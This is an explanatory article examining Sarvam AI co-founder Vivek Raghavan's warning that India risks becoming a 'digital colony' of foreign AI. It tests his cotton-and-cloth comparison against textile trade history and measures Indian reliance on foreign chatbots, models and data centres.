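# The Warning That India Could Become a "Digital Colony" of Foreign AI

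## What did Vivek Raghavan say about India and foreign AI?

Vivek Raghavan is a co-founder of Sarvam AI, an Indian company that builds AI models for Indian languages. In February, October and November 2026, he warned that India could become a "digital colony", by which he means a country that depends on others for a core technology and supplies them with data in return. He expanded the warning over those months. His remedy is sovereign AI, which a country can build, run and change without another country's permission.

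### The October remarks

The Indian magazine Business Today reported the October remarks in *India risks becoming a 'digital colony' without its own AI foundations* (2026), published on 26 October. Raghavan told an audience of students that they should experiment and reskill. He also wanted them to build sovereign AI that works for all of India's varied population, and so to help decide where the country's technology goes next. The magazine summed up the theme as "From Aadhaar to AI". Aadhaar is India's digital identity programme, which Raghavan helped build.

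Five days later, Hindustan Times published *Sarvam AI co-founder warns India risks becoming a 'digital colony'* (2026), which focused instead on India's reliance on foreign AI platforms and on user data. It also reported Raghavan's call for homegrown AI.

The venue is unconfirmed, and it is unclear whether the two outlets covered the same speech. Both reports include the phrase "digital colony" and the call to build at home, but their emphasis differs. The five-day gap is consistent with either a late write-up of one talk or a second talk.

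Only the call to develop sovereign systems follows from the warning that India could become a digital colony. The advice to students is only loosely connected to it, because a student can experiment with any AI tool, including foreign ones, and learning new skills may be sensible whoever owns the models.

### February: dependence

Raghavan had used the phrase eight months earlier, on 20 February, in a keynote at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. A transcript is in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026).

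Raghavan began by arguing that, in the long run, sovereignty will always beat "transitory technical advantages" such as having the largest model or the fastest chip. His evidence was Aadhaar. Many of the technologies in that field had been proprietary, but the people who built Aadhaar made their own as open-source public infrastructure. That work led to the India Stack, a set of shared digital systems on which other services run.

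Raghavan said AI affects every part of human life, so India must understand it "from the foundational level". Otherwise, he said in a Press Trust of India report carried by NewsDrum (2026), India would become "a digital colony dependent on other countries for this core, core technology". He called building the technology a mandate and said India had no option.

Aadhaar is a single, favourable case. A government agency ran the programme, and no foreign competitor was releasing a better Indian identity system every few months. A company that trains AI models has rivals that release better models that often. Aadhaar shows that Indian engineers can build a technology for a billion people, but it does not show that a technical lead in AI will be temporary.

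The rest of the keynote was about why India could succeed. The country has 22 official languages, and by Raghavan's account the way people speak changes every 50 kilometres. He presented this diversity as an advantage to anyone who can capture it. Demand is large and buyers are careful about cost, which pushes developers towards efficient systems. He pointed to UPI, India's instant payment system, as proof that a service in India can be better than its equivalents anywhere else. He then discussed Sarvam's products and the team of 15 young people who, he said, had built its models. He gave them the credit and called himself their spokesperson, which set a precedent for the appeal to the young in October.

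In that passage, "colony" refers only to dependence. In the February speech, Raghavan credited diverse Indian data for the quality of Sarvam's speech models, but he did not describe data as something India was giving away.

### From spring to November: data

Raghavan had already called a sovereign AI ecosystem "both timely and essential" in August 2025, in Business Today's *India needs a sovereign AI ecosystem* (2025). In June 2026, the magazine quoted a variant of the warning, "technological colonisation", in *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026), and judged that a new US restriction on access to advanced AI had lent it weight. A day later, after a Sarvam funding round that the magazine put at $300 million, he called for spending on domestic models, computing power and talent in Business Today's *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer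 optional* (2026). By mid-November, the colony phrase had appeared in a Financial Times headline about Sarvam, which the Swedish news site Techkoll picked up in *Sarvam har fått statligt stöd och hämtat 234 miljoner dollar* (2026).

Raghavan made his fullest statement on 17 November, in a keynote at the Bengaluru Tech Summit. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports that he objected to "renting the stack", that is, paying to use foreign AI instead of building models at home. He said India's status as the largest user of ChatGPT, a point of national pride, was not a good thing. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said, comparing this with India a century ago, which exported cotton and imported cloth. Business Today's *India's ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026) also led with the comparison the next day.

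The comparison relies on a mechanism that the February passage lacked. When a user in India types a question, it goes to a company abroad, which uses it to train its model. The model becomes more responsive and more nuanced, so more Indians use it and send more questions. If that is right, each year of heavy use deepens India's dependence and widens the gap that an Indian developer has to close. This argument is stronger than the one from February, and it is also easier to test because each step is a factual claim.

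Raghavan also gave four conditions for the spread of AI in India: Indian languages, voice as the first interface, low data cost, and design for scale. He said almost 57 per cent of people prefer to use AI in their own language, though Business Standard's report gives no source for the figure. He acknowledged that AI models, which are mostly English-first, have become better in Indian languages, but said AI for India has to be native to them.

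### Raghavan's career and his interest

Raghavan holds a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering from Carnegie Mellon University, according to SEMICON India's speaker biography, *Vivek Raghavan*. He returned to India from Silicon Valley and by his own account spent about 15 years on Aadhaar. *Dr Vivek Raghavan*, from TDU, a university that gave him an honorary degree in 2025, lists his posts as chief product manager and biometric architect at UIDAI, the agency that runs Aadhaar.

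Raghavan next worked on language technology as chief mentor of AI4Bharat, which builds open datasets and models for Indian languages. He also advised Bhashini, the government's translation mission, as chief AI evangelist at the EkStep foundation, according to Ashoka University's *Building Generative AI for (in) India*. Outlook Business' *Changemakers 2024* describes how he then founded Sarvam with Pratyush Kumar to build India's own large language model. In August 2026, TIME named him one of the 100 most influential people in AI, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam AI co-founder Vivek Raghavan named among TIME's top AI leaders* (2026).

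Raghavan's firm, Sarvam, sells what he recommends. If Indian ministries, banks and companies decide that foreign AI is a danger, Sarvam is among the first suppliers they will turn to, and several already have. India Education Diary's *IBM and Sarvam Collaborate to Advance Full Stack Sovereignty for AI* (2026) describes how Sarvam joined the American company IBM in August 2026 in offering sovereign AI to government and regulated businesses. Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026), published on 27 October between the two press reports of Raghavan's October remarks, describes an agreement that covers research, training and decision support. On the day of the Bengaluru speech, Sarvam opened Token Factory, which rents out AI models running on chips in India.

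Raghavan has been open about the connection. BestMediaInfo's *Picture abhi baaki hai* reports that minutes after the February keynote, a reporter asked him why the media company JioStar had chosen OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over an Indian firm such as Sarvam. He replied that one would have to ask Jio, then added, "Now is the time to invest in Indian companies." The state also has an interest. In the keynote, Raghavan said Sarvam could not have trained its large language models without a grant of computing time from the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme approved in March 2024 that subsidises computing power and model building.

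Raghavan's financial interest in Sarvam doesn't make the warning false. He worked on public technology and Indian-language AI before he started the company, and he may well have started it because he believed the argument for it. But his claims about Sarvam's quality and about what India would gain by buying Indian AI need support from people who don't profit from them.

### The terms of the argument

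Engineers call the layers of an AI service the **AI stack**. The bottom layer is chips, mainly GPUs, which most large models run on. Above it are the data centres and cloud services that house the chips, then the models, then the applications. In February, Raghavan listed only models, applications and infrastructure. He did not list chips separately, although a country can own its models and still buy every chip from abroad.

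A **foundation model** is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks, from translating a form to writing software. ChatGPT runs on foundation models. Developers usually give a model's size in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Sarvam's largest model at the February summit had 105 billion parameters.

In **training**, the developer sets the model's parameters by running an enormous amount of text through it, split into pieces called tokens, and adjusting them until its predictions improve. **Inference** is running the finished model to answer requests. When someone in Pune asks ChatGPT about a land record, the parameters don't change. The question can improve the model only if the company keeps it and uses it in later training. In his November argument, Raghavan treats the two steps as one.

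The developer of an **open-weight model** publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable machines can download and run it. A hospital in Mumbai could run a foreign open-weight model on its own computers without sending any data abroad. The developer could not take back the downloaded copy, though it could decline to publish the next version. Such models are hard to place in a warning that divides AI into foreign and homegrown. Raghavan favours openness in his own work. In Asianet Newsable's *India now has confidence to create tech, not just use it*, he told people with the skills to "take it and do whatever you want with it", referring to a model Sarvam was building.

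People who favour **sovereign AI** disagree about how much of it is enough. Sorabh Bajaj, who directs the Centre for Digital Learning at FLAME University in Pune, says it requires local language models built from scratch. In February, Raghavan called this rule number one for Sarvam's models. The columnist Rajeev Srinivasan (2026) argues in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty* that India need not win the model race but must be a country that nobody can switch off. A foreign open-weight model on Indian machines would fail Bajaj's standard but might meet Srinivasan's. Token Factory is also a mixed case because it offers global models alongside Sarvam's own. It is more useful to judge sovereignty by degree, layer by layer.

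### Five claims in one warning

Raghavan's warning contains five claims, and a person could accept some without accepting the others. For example, one could agree that Indians rely heavily on foreign models but deny that they lose any data by doing so. One could also accept every harm he describes and still doubt his proposed solution.

1. **India depends on foreign AI.** This is in every version of the warning. In November he supported it with the number of Indians on ChatGPT, but heavy use of one application says little about the other layers, or about how hard it would be to switch.

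2. **Indians' data flows out and improves foreign models.** Hindustan Times reported his concern about user data in October, and he spelled out the mechanism in November. It needs both halves to be true: the questions must leave India, and the companies must train on them.

3. **Foreign suppliers could withdraw access.** Raghavan comes at this indirectly. After the February keynote he said that if foreign countries control the foundational technologies, a time will come when Indians "won't be able to do these things ourselves", which is a fear of lost ability more than of a cut connection. Business Standard, in its November report, made the harder point that the US and China might use AI as a bargaining chip. Access can also shrink through price. Tanuj Bhojwani, head of the community People+AI, told Outlook Business that foreign providers would raise their prices once they needed to recover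 their costs, and would charge in dollars.

4. **Foreign models serve Indians poorly.** Raghavan told Asianet Newsable that Indian content makes up about 0.1 per cent of what global models train on, against at least 10 to 20 per cent of the tokens in Sarvam's. Those are his own estimates, and they measure what goes into a model. Users care about what comes out, and there he conceded in Bengaluru that the foreign models have improved.

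5. **Building models at home is the remedy.** Here his commercial interest matters most, and here a colleague from the Aadhaar years has taken another line. Nandan Nilekani, an architect of Aadhaar and now chairman of the software company Infosys, has championed India as the world's capital of AI uses, a position that Business Today set against Raghavan's in June. A country could pursue that aim largely with models that other people built.

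## What is a digital colony, and does the comparison with cotton hold?

"Digital colony" has no agreed meaning. Writers who use it or similar terms disagree about what foreign companies take from a country and how, and some would distrust the remedy Raghavan proposes. His comparison with cotton and cloth is easier to test because economic historians have measured that trade.

### Where the idea comes from

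The oldest source is the "drain of wealth" argument, which Dadabhai Naoroji, a founder of the Indian National Congress and a member of the British Parliament from 1892 to 1895, developed from the 1860s. He held that Britain took money from India through the colonial administration. Indian taxes paid for British officials' salaries and pensions, the army, and interest on debt held in London, and much of that money left the country. To cover the payments, India had to export more goods than it imported, and it received nothing for the difference. Naoroji objected to this missing return, so by his argument a bale of cotton that Britain paid for in full was not a drain.

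Other Indian thinkers of the colonial era focused on trade. According to The India Forum (2025), they wanted tariffs to promote national development and offset an unfair economic relationship. Raghavan's comparison is closer to their complaint than to Naoroji's.

Two bodies of academic work dominate the modern discussion, although *An intellectual history of digital colonialism* (Nothias, 2025) also credits earlier precedents and activists in the Global South. One is by Michael Kwet. His *Digital colonialism* (2019) uses South Africa as a case study to argue that American multinationals control the software, hardware and network connections that other countries depend on, and use that control to extract resources through rent and surveillance.

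In a later essay with the same main title, Kwet defines digital colonialism as the use of digital technology to dominate another nation politically, economically and socially. He describes the same loop between data and users that Raghavan set out in Bengaluru. Unlike Raghavan, he also counts labour among the things taken. He notes that a content moderator in India, who removes disturbing material from social media, can earn as little as $3,500 a year.

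The other body of work, on "data colonialism", is by Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who argue that companies take daily life itself, in the form of data. In *Data Colonialism* (2018) they reject the slogan that data is the new oil, because oil exists in nature and data does not exist until someone captures it. Companies capture it through what they call data relations, arrangements that turn ordinary activity into a continuous stream of data. Kwet regards the United States as the one dominant power, whereas Couldry and Mejias identify at least two, the United States and China, according to *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022).

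According to Couldry and Mejias (2022), in *The Decolonial Turn in Data and Technology Research*, Jim Thatcher and colleagues proposed the term "data colonialism" in 2016, but only as a metaphor. Couldry and Mejias mean it literally, and said in an interview in *Security implications of digitalization* (2021) that data colonialism "is not a metaphor". They think it operates wherever people connect to digital infrastructure, so Americans can be subject to it as well as Indians. An Indian company that gathered Indians' data in the same way would be taking part in it too.

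The two terms overlap. *In Consideration of Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2023) treats digital colonialism as the wider term, covering infrastructure and hardware as well as data. Raghavan's February speech was about dependence, which fits the wider term, and in November he added the narrower one.

People in Indian business were using this language years before Raghavan. In December 2018 Mukesh Ambani, chairman of the energy and telecoms conglomerate Reliance Industries, said "data colonisation" was as bad as earlier colonisation (The Week, 2018). He said corporations, especially global ones, were making money from data that belonged to Indians. He compared a company that holds data to a bank with a safe-deposit locker, saying that the bank may not gamble with the contents and keep the winnings. Ambani wanted control of the data brought back to India and backed the authorities' efforts to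 make companies store it there.

A month later, at a summit in Gujarat, Ambani invoked Gandhi and called for a new movement against data colonisation, as The Week (2019) reported. A column in the Indian Express (2019) described his campaign as one of the efforts by private capital worldwide to shape the rules of the digital age. Like Raghavan, he ran a company that could gain if foreign rivals faced tighter rules.

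The academic critics seldom recommend national champions. The historian Quinn Slobodian gives two reasons in *Digital Bandung*, an essay in The Ideas Letter. The most effective national controls on the internet have come from authoritarian states, above all China, and many critics fear that a new elite at home would take over the power. Raghavan has adopted the critics' account of the problem but not their doubts about this solution.

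### What happened to Indian cloth

India was a leading exporter of textiles in the early eighteenth century. By the mid-nineteenth century, British producers had taken its export markets and much of its home market, according to *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2008).

The table below shows the share of the Indian market that imports supplied. The estimates for 1800, 1833 and 1877 come from Williamson's *Globalization and the Great Divergence* (2008). The other shares are calculated from the cloth quantities in Macmillan's *Cotton Textile Production and Consumption in India* and Sandberg's *Lancashire in Decline* (1974). These calculated shares are approximate because handloom output is an estimate.

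| Period | Imports as a share of the Indian cloth market | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | None; net exports equal to 6–7% of the market | Williamson |
| 1833 | 5% | Williamson |
| 1861 | About 25% (British cloth only) | Macmillan |
| 1877 | 58–65% | Williamson |
| 1909–13 average | About 55% | Sandberg |
| 1926–27 | About a third | Sandberg |
| 1930–31 | About 18% | Sandberg |

Williamson divides the decline into two periods. Between about 1760 and 1810, India lost much of its export trade, mostly to British cloth that people still made in cottages. The breakup of the Mughal empire and more frequent droughts had reduced harvests and raised the price of grain. Textile workers lived near subsistence, so their money wages had to rise too, which made Indian cloth less competitive. Between about 1810 and 1860, British factories and cheaper shipping drove down the price of cloth around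 the world, and India lost much of its home market.

The evidence for the domestic causes comes from India's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports. If cheap British manufactures had caused most of the decline in Indian industry, that ratio should have risen steeply. Between 1800 and 1870 it rose by only 15 per cent in India, against more than 200 per cent in Latin America, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. Yet India lost at least as much of its industry as those regions did.

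Such a loss could also happen without colonial rule. The Ottoman Empire was an independent state, and Williamson estimates that imports rose from 3 per cent of its textile market in the 1820s to between 62 and 89 per cent in the 1870s. In Mexico they rose only from 25 to 40 per cent over a similar period. The Ottoman case makes "colony" a weaker explanation of what happened to Indian cloth, but it supports the underlying warning, since a self-governing country can lose an industry in the same way.

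Indian weaving survived. Indian production for the home market fell 12 per cent by Macmillan's figures, from 1,741 million yards in 1801 to 1,538 million in 1861, while British cloth supplied a growing population. Sandberg doubts that handloom output fell at all after 1815. Cheap British yarn probably helped the weavers, and by 1880 India was importing enough of it to weave nearly 250 million yards of cloth by hand.

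The spinners who had made yarn by hand fared much worse. Williamson reproduces estimates that spinning and weaving together supported about 12.6 per cent of the population of Gangetic Bihar in 1809–13 and 1.3 per cent in 1901. Raghavan's audience would have known the story of this decline from school. A history textbook from NCERT, which produces India's national school curriculum, describes reports of decline and desolation from most weaving regions by the 1850s.

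### Was it 100 years ago?

In 1926, 100 years before Raghavan's November speech, India was a colony, but it depended less on foreign cloth than it once had. By Sandberg's figures, Indian mills wove about 2,317 million square yards in 1926–27 and the country imported 1,788 million. Mill output had roughly doubled since 1913, and handlooms wove at least another billion yards.

The other half of the comparison, exporting raw cotton, fits India's trade with Britain in the 1920s even less well. Sidney Webb, then President of the Board of Trade, told Parliament that British mills had used about 236,000 hundredweight of Indian cotton in 1922, according to Hansard (1924). At the rate Sandberg uses for Italy to convert raw cotton into cloth, that would make about 120 million yards. Britain sent India about 1,500 million yards that year, so most of the cloth must have been made from cotton grown elsewhere.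 The exchange of raw cotton for cloth is clearer in India's trade with Japan, which in 1934 signed a treaty tying its cloth exports to India to its purchases of Indian cotton.

The 1870s, when imports supplied around 60 per cent of the market, would have been a better date. The mistake matters because 1926 falls in the middle of a recovery. Between 1900 and 1913 the number of power looms in India more than doubled without tariff protection. The First World War then cut off much of the foreign supply, and import duties on cloth rose to 7.5 per cent in 1917, 11 per cent in 1921 and, for British cloth, to 25 per cent in 1931. By the late 1930s India was exporting cheap cloth again. So in the history Raghavan cites, an Indian industry recovered under a colonial government, although it took about half a century.

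### Where the comparison holds

The importing half of the comparison holds up well. Indians use a finished product that foreign companies make. The most valuable work, training the model, happens abroad, and the skills and profits from it build up there too.

The comparison with cotton is weaker on the export side. By Raghavan's own estimate, India supplies only a small share of the text that global models train on, though chat data is separate and may matter more. In 1922, Lancashire's mills could have clothed their Indian customers without any Indian cotton, and a foreign AI company may not need Indian data either.

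Cheap imports can undercut local producers in both cotton and AI. Handloom weavers could not match the price of factory cloth, and Indian developers have trouble charging for a chatbot when a foreign one is free. But the weavers lost work they already had, whereas Indian developers risk never winning a market. The case for helping the developers is therefore an infant-industry argument, which holds that a new industry may need temporary support until it can compete.

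Imported yarn may be a better parallel for foreign AI than imported cloth. The yarn probably put many Indian spinners out of work but kept many weavers in business. A foreign open-weight model could similarly take customers from Indian companies that train foundation models while helping those that build applications on it.

### Where it breaks down

**Data can be copied.** Cotton shipped to Lancashire is no longer in India, but someone who types a question into ChatGPT can still put the same question to an Indian model. Couldry and Mejias reply in *Data Colonialism* that the harm comes from continuous tracking, which creates new opportunities for discrimination and for influencing behaviour, whether or not anyone loses the data. Kwet's reply, that the company holding the data pulls ahead and everyone else becomes more dependent, is more useful to Raghavan.

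Kwet's reply works as long as rivals cannot get equivalent data. In practice, a foreign company holds millions of conversations that an Indian competitor does not have. But if exclusive possession is the problem, a rule requiring companies to share data might solve it without a national model.

**Users choose the service, and many pay nothing.** Slobodian argues that the literature on data colonialism often leaves out the real pleasure and convenience people get from their devices. He adds that colonized people could hardly miss their subordination, while most users never see their data being harvested.

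Defenders of the term question how free the choice is. Couldry and Mejias compare clicking "accept" on terms of service to the Requerimiento, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read to people who could not understand it. *From Distorted Mirrors to Sovereign Reflections* (2026) argues that the average user cannot meaningfully refuse the digital systems behind banking, job applications and healthcare. Toussaint Nothias, who studies American technology companies in Africa, warns in NYU's *Digital Power Dynamics* against confusing "free of charge" with "free".

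These replies are strong for services people cannot avoid but weak for a chatbot they can close. They would be stronger if Indian banks, hospitals and government offices came to run on foreign models. A simpler reply is that Indians who bought Lancashire cloth often chose it too, because it was cheap, and their choice did not help India's spinners.

**The biggest difference from the cotton era is that no colonial government sets India's tariffs.** Before 1917 India charged a 3.5 per cent duty on imported cotton cloth and an equal tax on cloth from its own mills, which cancelled the protection. *The Impact of Interwar Protection* (Arthi, Lampe and colleagues, 2020) explains that in 1921 Britain accepted a convention that India could set its own fiscal policy, but kept a veto. Six years later members of Parliament were still asking why the government had refused Indian mills the protection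 its own Textile Tariff Board had recommended (Hansard, 1927).

Even the high tariffs of the 1930s partly served British interests. Arthi and colleagues estimate that Indian protection cut total imports by about 10 per cent but raised imports of British cotton cloth by roughly half, largely because competitors such as Japan faced heavier duties. Sandberg had blamed the tariffs for much of Lancashire's decline in India, so historians disagree about who benefited.

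Today the Indian government can tax a foreign AI company, regulate it, block it or pay for a competitor. Couldry and Mejias answer that the legacy of colonialism, which they call coloniality, outlasts colonial rule. Kwet points to corporate pressure on governments, such as Microsoft's attempts to stop African governments from adopting free software. But lobbying a government is very different from appointing one. Slobodian notes that states have become much better at blocking digital services and forcing companies to comply, and cites Brazil's legal action against the social network X. The defense of the colonial comparison succeeds only where a government depends so heavily on a supplier that it cannot risk using its powers.

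### A working definition

García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo (2026) reviewed the uses of "digital colonialism" and recommend saying "data extractivism" instead when the phrase is meant as a metaphor, as it is here. That term would fit Raghavan's point about data but leave out his point about dependence.

A country's reliance on foreign AI would deserve the name "digital colony" if it met four conditions:

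1. **It cannot easily leave.** The country uses foreign AI for work it cannot do without, and replacing it would take years or cost more than it can bear.
2. **It gives up more than it gets.** Data, labour or money flows out, and the country receives too little in return.
3. **The gap feeds itself.** What flows out strengthens the foreign suppliers, so local developers fall further behind.
4. **Its government cannot change the terms.** Laws, taxes or support for a competitor would either fail or provoke a response the country could not withstand.

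The first condition alone describes ordinary dependence. A country that buys all its airliners abroad meets it, but nobody calls that country a colony. The fourth condition matters most, because a government that can change the terms can also address the other three. A country may meet the conditions for one layer of AI, such as chips, but not for another.

India's cloth trade in the 1870s meets most of this test. Imports supplied more than half the market, local spinning had shrunk and Indians had no control over tariffs. The second condition is doubtful because British buyers paid for the cotton, and the drain Naoroji described happened through taxes and official payments. By 1926 the third condition no longer held, because Indian mills were gaining on Lancashire even though Britain still had final say over tariffs.

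## How much of the AI used in India comes from abroad?

Most of the AI used in India comes from abroad, but that matters more at some layers of the AI stack than at others. Indians mainly use American chatbots, which they could stop using at any time. Indian software companies are adopting foreign models that would take longer to replace. Nearly all of this AI runs on chips that India cannot make and probably won't be able to for at least a decade.

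### Is India the largest user of ChatGPT?

Raghavan told his Bengaluru audience in November that India was ChatGPT's largest user. He was right by number of weekly users, though the ranking had been public for only two weeks. *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's Indian business, gave the ranking in an Economic Times interview published on 3 November. OpenAI had counted more than 100 million weekly users in India in February. In June, *OpenAI hires Uber India's chief as its first managing director* (Constantin, 2026) still described India as the company's second-largest market.

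Singh said the number of Indian users had doubled since January, but he gave no figure for January or November. Doubling February's 100 million would not give a reliable figure for November, because that count was a minimum and came from a different month.

India's first place in total users is also weak evidence of how deeply Indians rely on ChatGPT, because India has more than four times as many people as the United States. If India has only just overtaken the US, an American is still about four times as likely as an Indian to use the service.

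The separate, older claim about students comes from Raghav Gupta, OpenAI's head of education for India and the Asia-Pacific region, who said in September that India had the largest student population on ChatGPT (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *India is OpenAI’s biggest student market globally*). He spoke of "millions" of students without giving a number. OpenAI has supplied more than 100,000 licences for ChatGPT Edu, its version for universities, to institutions such as the management school IIM Ahmedabad and the medical institute AIIMS New Delhi. Most of the students must therefore be using ordinary accounts they chose themselves.

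### How many people use each chatbot?

Sensor Tower, which estimates app use and spending, provides the best comparison across companies. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports most of the figures below. Perplexity's user count is a Sensor Tower estimate from Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026). A crore is ten million, and the dollar amounts are approximate.

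| App | Monthly users in India | Spending in India, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 330 million in May 2026, up from 297 million in December | Rs 112.8 crore ($12 million) |
| Gemini (Google) | 229 million in May 2026 | – |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 72.3 million in May 2026, up from 13.3 million in December | Rs 62.2 crore ($7 million) |
| Perplexity | About 14 million in July 2026 | Rs 5.8 crore ($0.6 million) |
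| Grok (xAI) | – | Rs 20.4 crore ($2 million) |

All five apps are American. Many people use more than one, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once.

The 330 million figure looks high. Business Standard's *AI, entertainment push app revenue to record $345 mn in Q2* (2026) gives another Sensor Tower figure, 358 million downloads of ChatGPT in India since its launch. If both figures covered only the phone app, the number of active users in May would equal more than 90% of all downloads since launch. People delete apps and replace their phones, so the monthly figure probably includes website visitors or is too high. OpenAI's own count is lower, but it measures weekly use and dates from February. By either count, ChatGPT has a very large audience in India.

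It is unclear how many people use Indus, Sarvam's chat app. Sarvam said in July that its inference service handled more than two million conversations and 10 million API calls a day. An API call is a request that one program sends to another, and a single customer's software can send thousands of them, so the number of calls can't be compared with ChatGPT's number of users.

App counts also leave out some of the Indian AI that people use in daily life. Sarvam's technology runs voice services for Aadhaar in 10 languages, and SBI Life Insurance is deploying Sarvam's conversational system, Samvaad, across 80 million customers. Many of those customers may never use it, and those who do may not know whose model they are talking to. But people can use an Indian model without installing an Indian chatbot, so the gap in app users is a poor measure of the gap in overall use.

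### Why are so many subscriptions free?

Foreign companies have spent the past 18 months giving Indians free access to their paid products. Perplexity, which answers questions by searching the web, started doing this in July 2025. It partnered with the telecoms operator Airtel to offer all 360 million Airtel customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, valued at Rs 17,000, according to Kanchwala (2025), in *Perplexity Tops App Store In India, Surpassing ChatGPT*.

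Begeek's figures show that Perplexity's monthly users in India rose from an average of about 2.6 million in the first half of 2025 to 22 million in October. Appfigures, another firm that tracks apps, found that downloads of ChatGPT and Claude stayed broadly stable while Perplexity's surged, so the free offer probably explains the jump, rather than a general rush to AI. Perplexity closed the offer to newcomers in January 2026. Downloads fell by more than 90 per cent over the next six months, and by July the app had lost 37 per cent of its peak users.

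Perplexity still had more than five times its earlier audience. Storyboard18's *Airtel's bold bet* had warned that the full price would be out of reach for the average Indian once the free year ended. Sensor Tower estimates that Indian spending on Perplexity was about 60 per cent higher from February to mid-August than while the offer was open. However, the free subscriptions renewed automatically, so some of the increase may come from people who forgot to cancel. Appfigures also put Perplexity's net revenue in India at only $156,000 in July 2026, or about one cent per monthly user.

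Google followed in October 2025 with a bigger offer of 18 free months of Google AI Pro, valued at Rs 35,100, for customers of Jio, another telecoms operator (Bordoloi, 2025, *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft*). The first subscriptions will run out around April 2027. Mukesh Ambani, who once campaigned against "data colonisation", now distributes Google's AI through Jio, which belongs to his company Reliance Industries.

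OpenAI gave a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheaper plan, to Indians who signed up from 4 November 2025. The plan renews at Rs 399 a month unless the user cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). The first renewals therefore fell due last month. Kanchwala (2026), in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, reports that some people who try to cancel can keep the plan for three months at Rs 99 a month. The offer may appear after they complain about the price and name Gemini as their alternative.

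Competition has so far prevented the price rises that Tanuj Bhojwani predicted, and OpenAI is looking for other sources of revenue. In August it announced that it would show ads to Indian users on its Free and Go plans, ahead of a planned stock market listing, according to IANS's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (2026).

These offers partly support Raghavan's case, because the companies that undercut Indian developers can afford to wait years for a profit. But the offers also show that users leave easily, as millions left Perplexity. They usually switch to another American service. Competition between OpenAI and Google protects Indians from a price rise by either company, but it does not reduce India's reliance on American companies as a group.

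### How much do Indians pay foreign AI companies?

Indian consumers pay very little for AI apps. From April to June, ChatGPT earned just over one rupee per user per month, if Sensor Tower's user count is right. Its revenue for the quarter would cover fewer than a million ChatGPT Go subscriptions at full price. Users spent about Rs 201 crore on the four apps with spending figures, roughly 6 per cent of the $345 million that Indians spent inside all mobile apps that quarter. These figures probably exclude payments made on company websites, and they come from a period when OpenAI was offering ChatGPT Go for free.

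Claude had about a fifth as many users as ChatGPT but more than half as much spending. Programmers may explain much of this gap, because people pay for tools that help them earn a living. When Anthropic opened its Bengaluru office in February 2026, it said nearly half of Claude's use in India was for computing and mathematical tasks, such as building applications.

Sarvam's revenue rose from Rs 1.5 crore to Rs 45.1 crore in the financial year to March 2026. ChatGPT took in two and a half times that annual total from Indian app users in a single quarter. Sarvam sells mainly to businesses and government, so the two don't compete directly for most of that money.

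Business spending on AI is harder to identify. Singh told the Economic Times that Indian companies were moving AI from trials into everyday operations, but he did not say how many customers there were. A company may pay for AI through a subscription, a cloud bill or the price of other software, and only the subscription is easy to recognise as AI spending.

India's IT services firms are the most exposed to foreign AI. They write and maintain software for clients around the world, and the industry earns more than $200 billion a year from exports. In December 2025 Microsoft announced that three of the largest, TCS, Infosys and Wipro, would each deploy more than 50,000 licences for Copilot, its AI assistant. These firms have tens of thousands of engineers but chose to buy an assistant from abroad, though the number of licences does not show how much work employees do with it.

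Indian firms could probably switch from one coding tool to another within weeks, since the tools do similar jobs. Giving up all the leading foreign tools would cost them much more, because competitors in other countries could offer the same work for less if they had a better coding model. That would put at risk the export income Indian firms earn with foreign AI, which is thousands of times larger than what Indian consumers spend on chatbots in a quarter.

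On payments alone, India does not yet meet the second condition for a digital colony, that it gives up more than it gets, because foreign companies are subsidising Indian consumers. This comparison leaves out the data that Indian users give those companies, which could change the balance.

### Who makes the models?

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each run on their maker's own models, so Indians who use them depend on foreign companies for both the application and the model. Other applications can run on another company's model. An Indian-owned app, for example, may send every question to OpenAI. A count of Indian AI start-ups would therefore overstate how much Indian AI there is.

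India has models of its own. Sarvam has released the large model it showed in February and a smaller one under an open-source licence, and it is building one with more than a trillion parameters. Rai writes in *India AI Impact Summit 2026* that the February model was the largest yet trained from scratch in India, but is smaller than the models behind Gemini and ChatGPT.

Foreign open-weight models are a middle option. For routine work such as summarising documents or answering customers, a company with decent engineers could switch to one in a few months, with much of that time spent on testing.

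Matching the best foreign models would take far longer, partly because many of India's strongest AI researchers work abroad. Suri (2025), in *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle*, cites a survey of top researchers in which nearly all the Indians had left the country in 2019, while almost 20 per cent were staying by 2022. These figures are several years old and show an improvement, but training researchers takes longer than buying computers. The leading companies are also still improving their models, so an Indian developer that reached today's standard in three years would still be behind.

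### Who owns the data centres?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing, the business of renting out computers over the internet. Synergy Research Group, which tracks the market, put their combined share of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at a little over 60 per cent in late 2025. India's own split may differ, but all three have promised to spend heavily there:

| Company | Announced investment in India |
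|---|---|
| Google | $15 billion over five years, for a data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam |
| Microsoft | $17.5 billion over four years |
| Amazon | $35 billion by 2030, across all its businesses, including retail |
| Reliance | $110 billion over seven years, for data centres and a national computing network |
| HCLTech, with Sarvam | $1.5 billion, for a data centre in Odisha |

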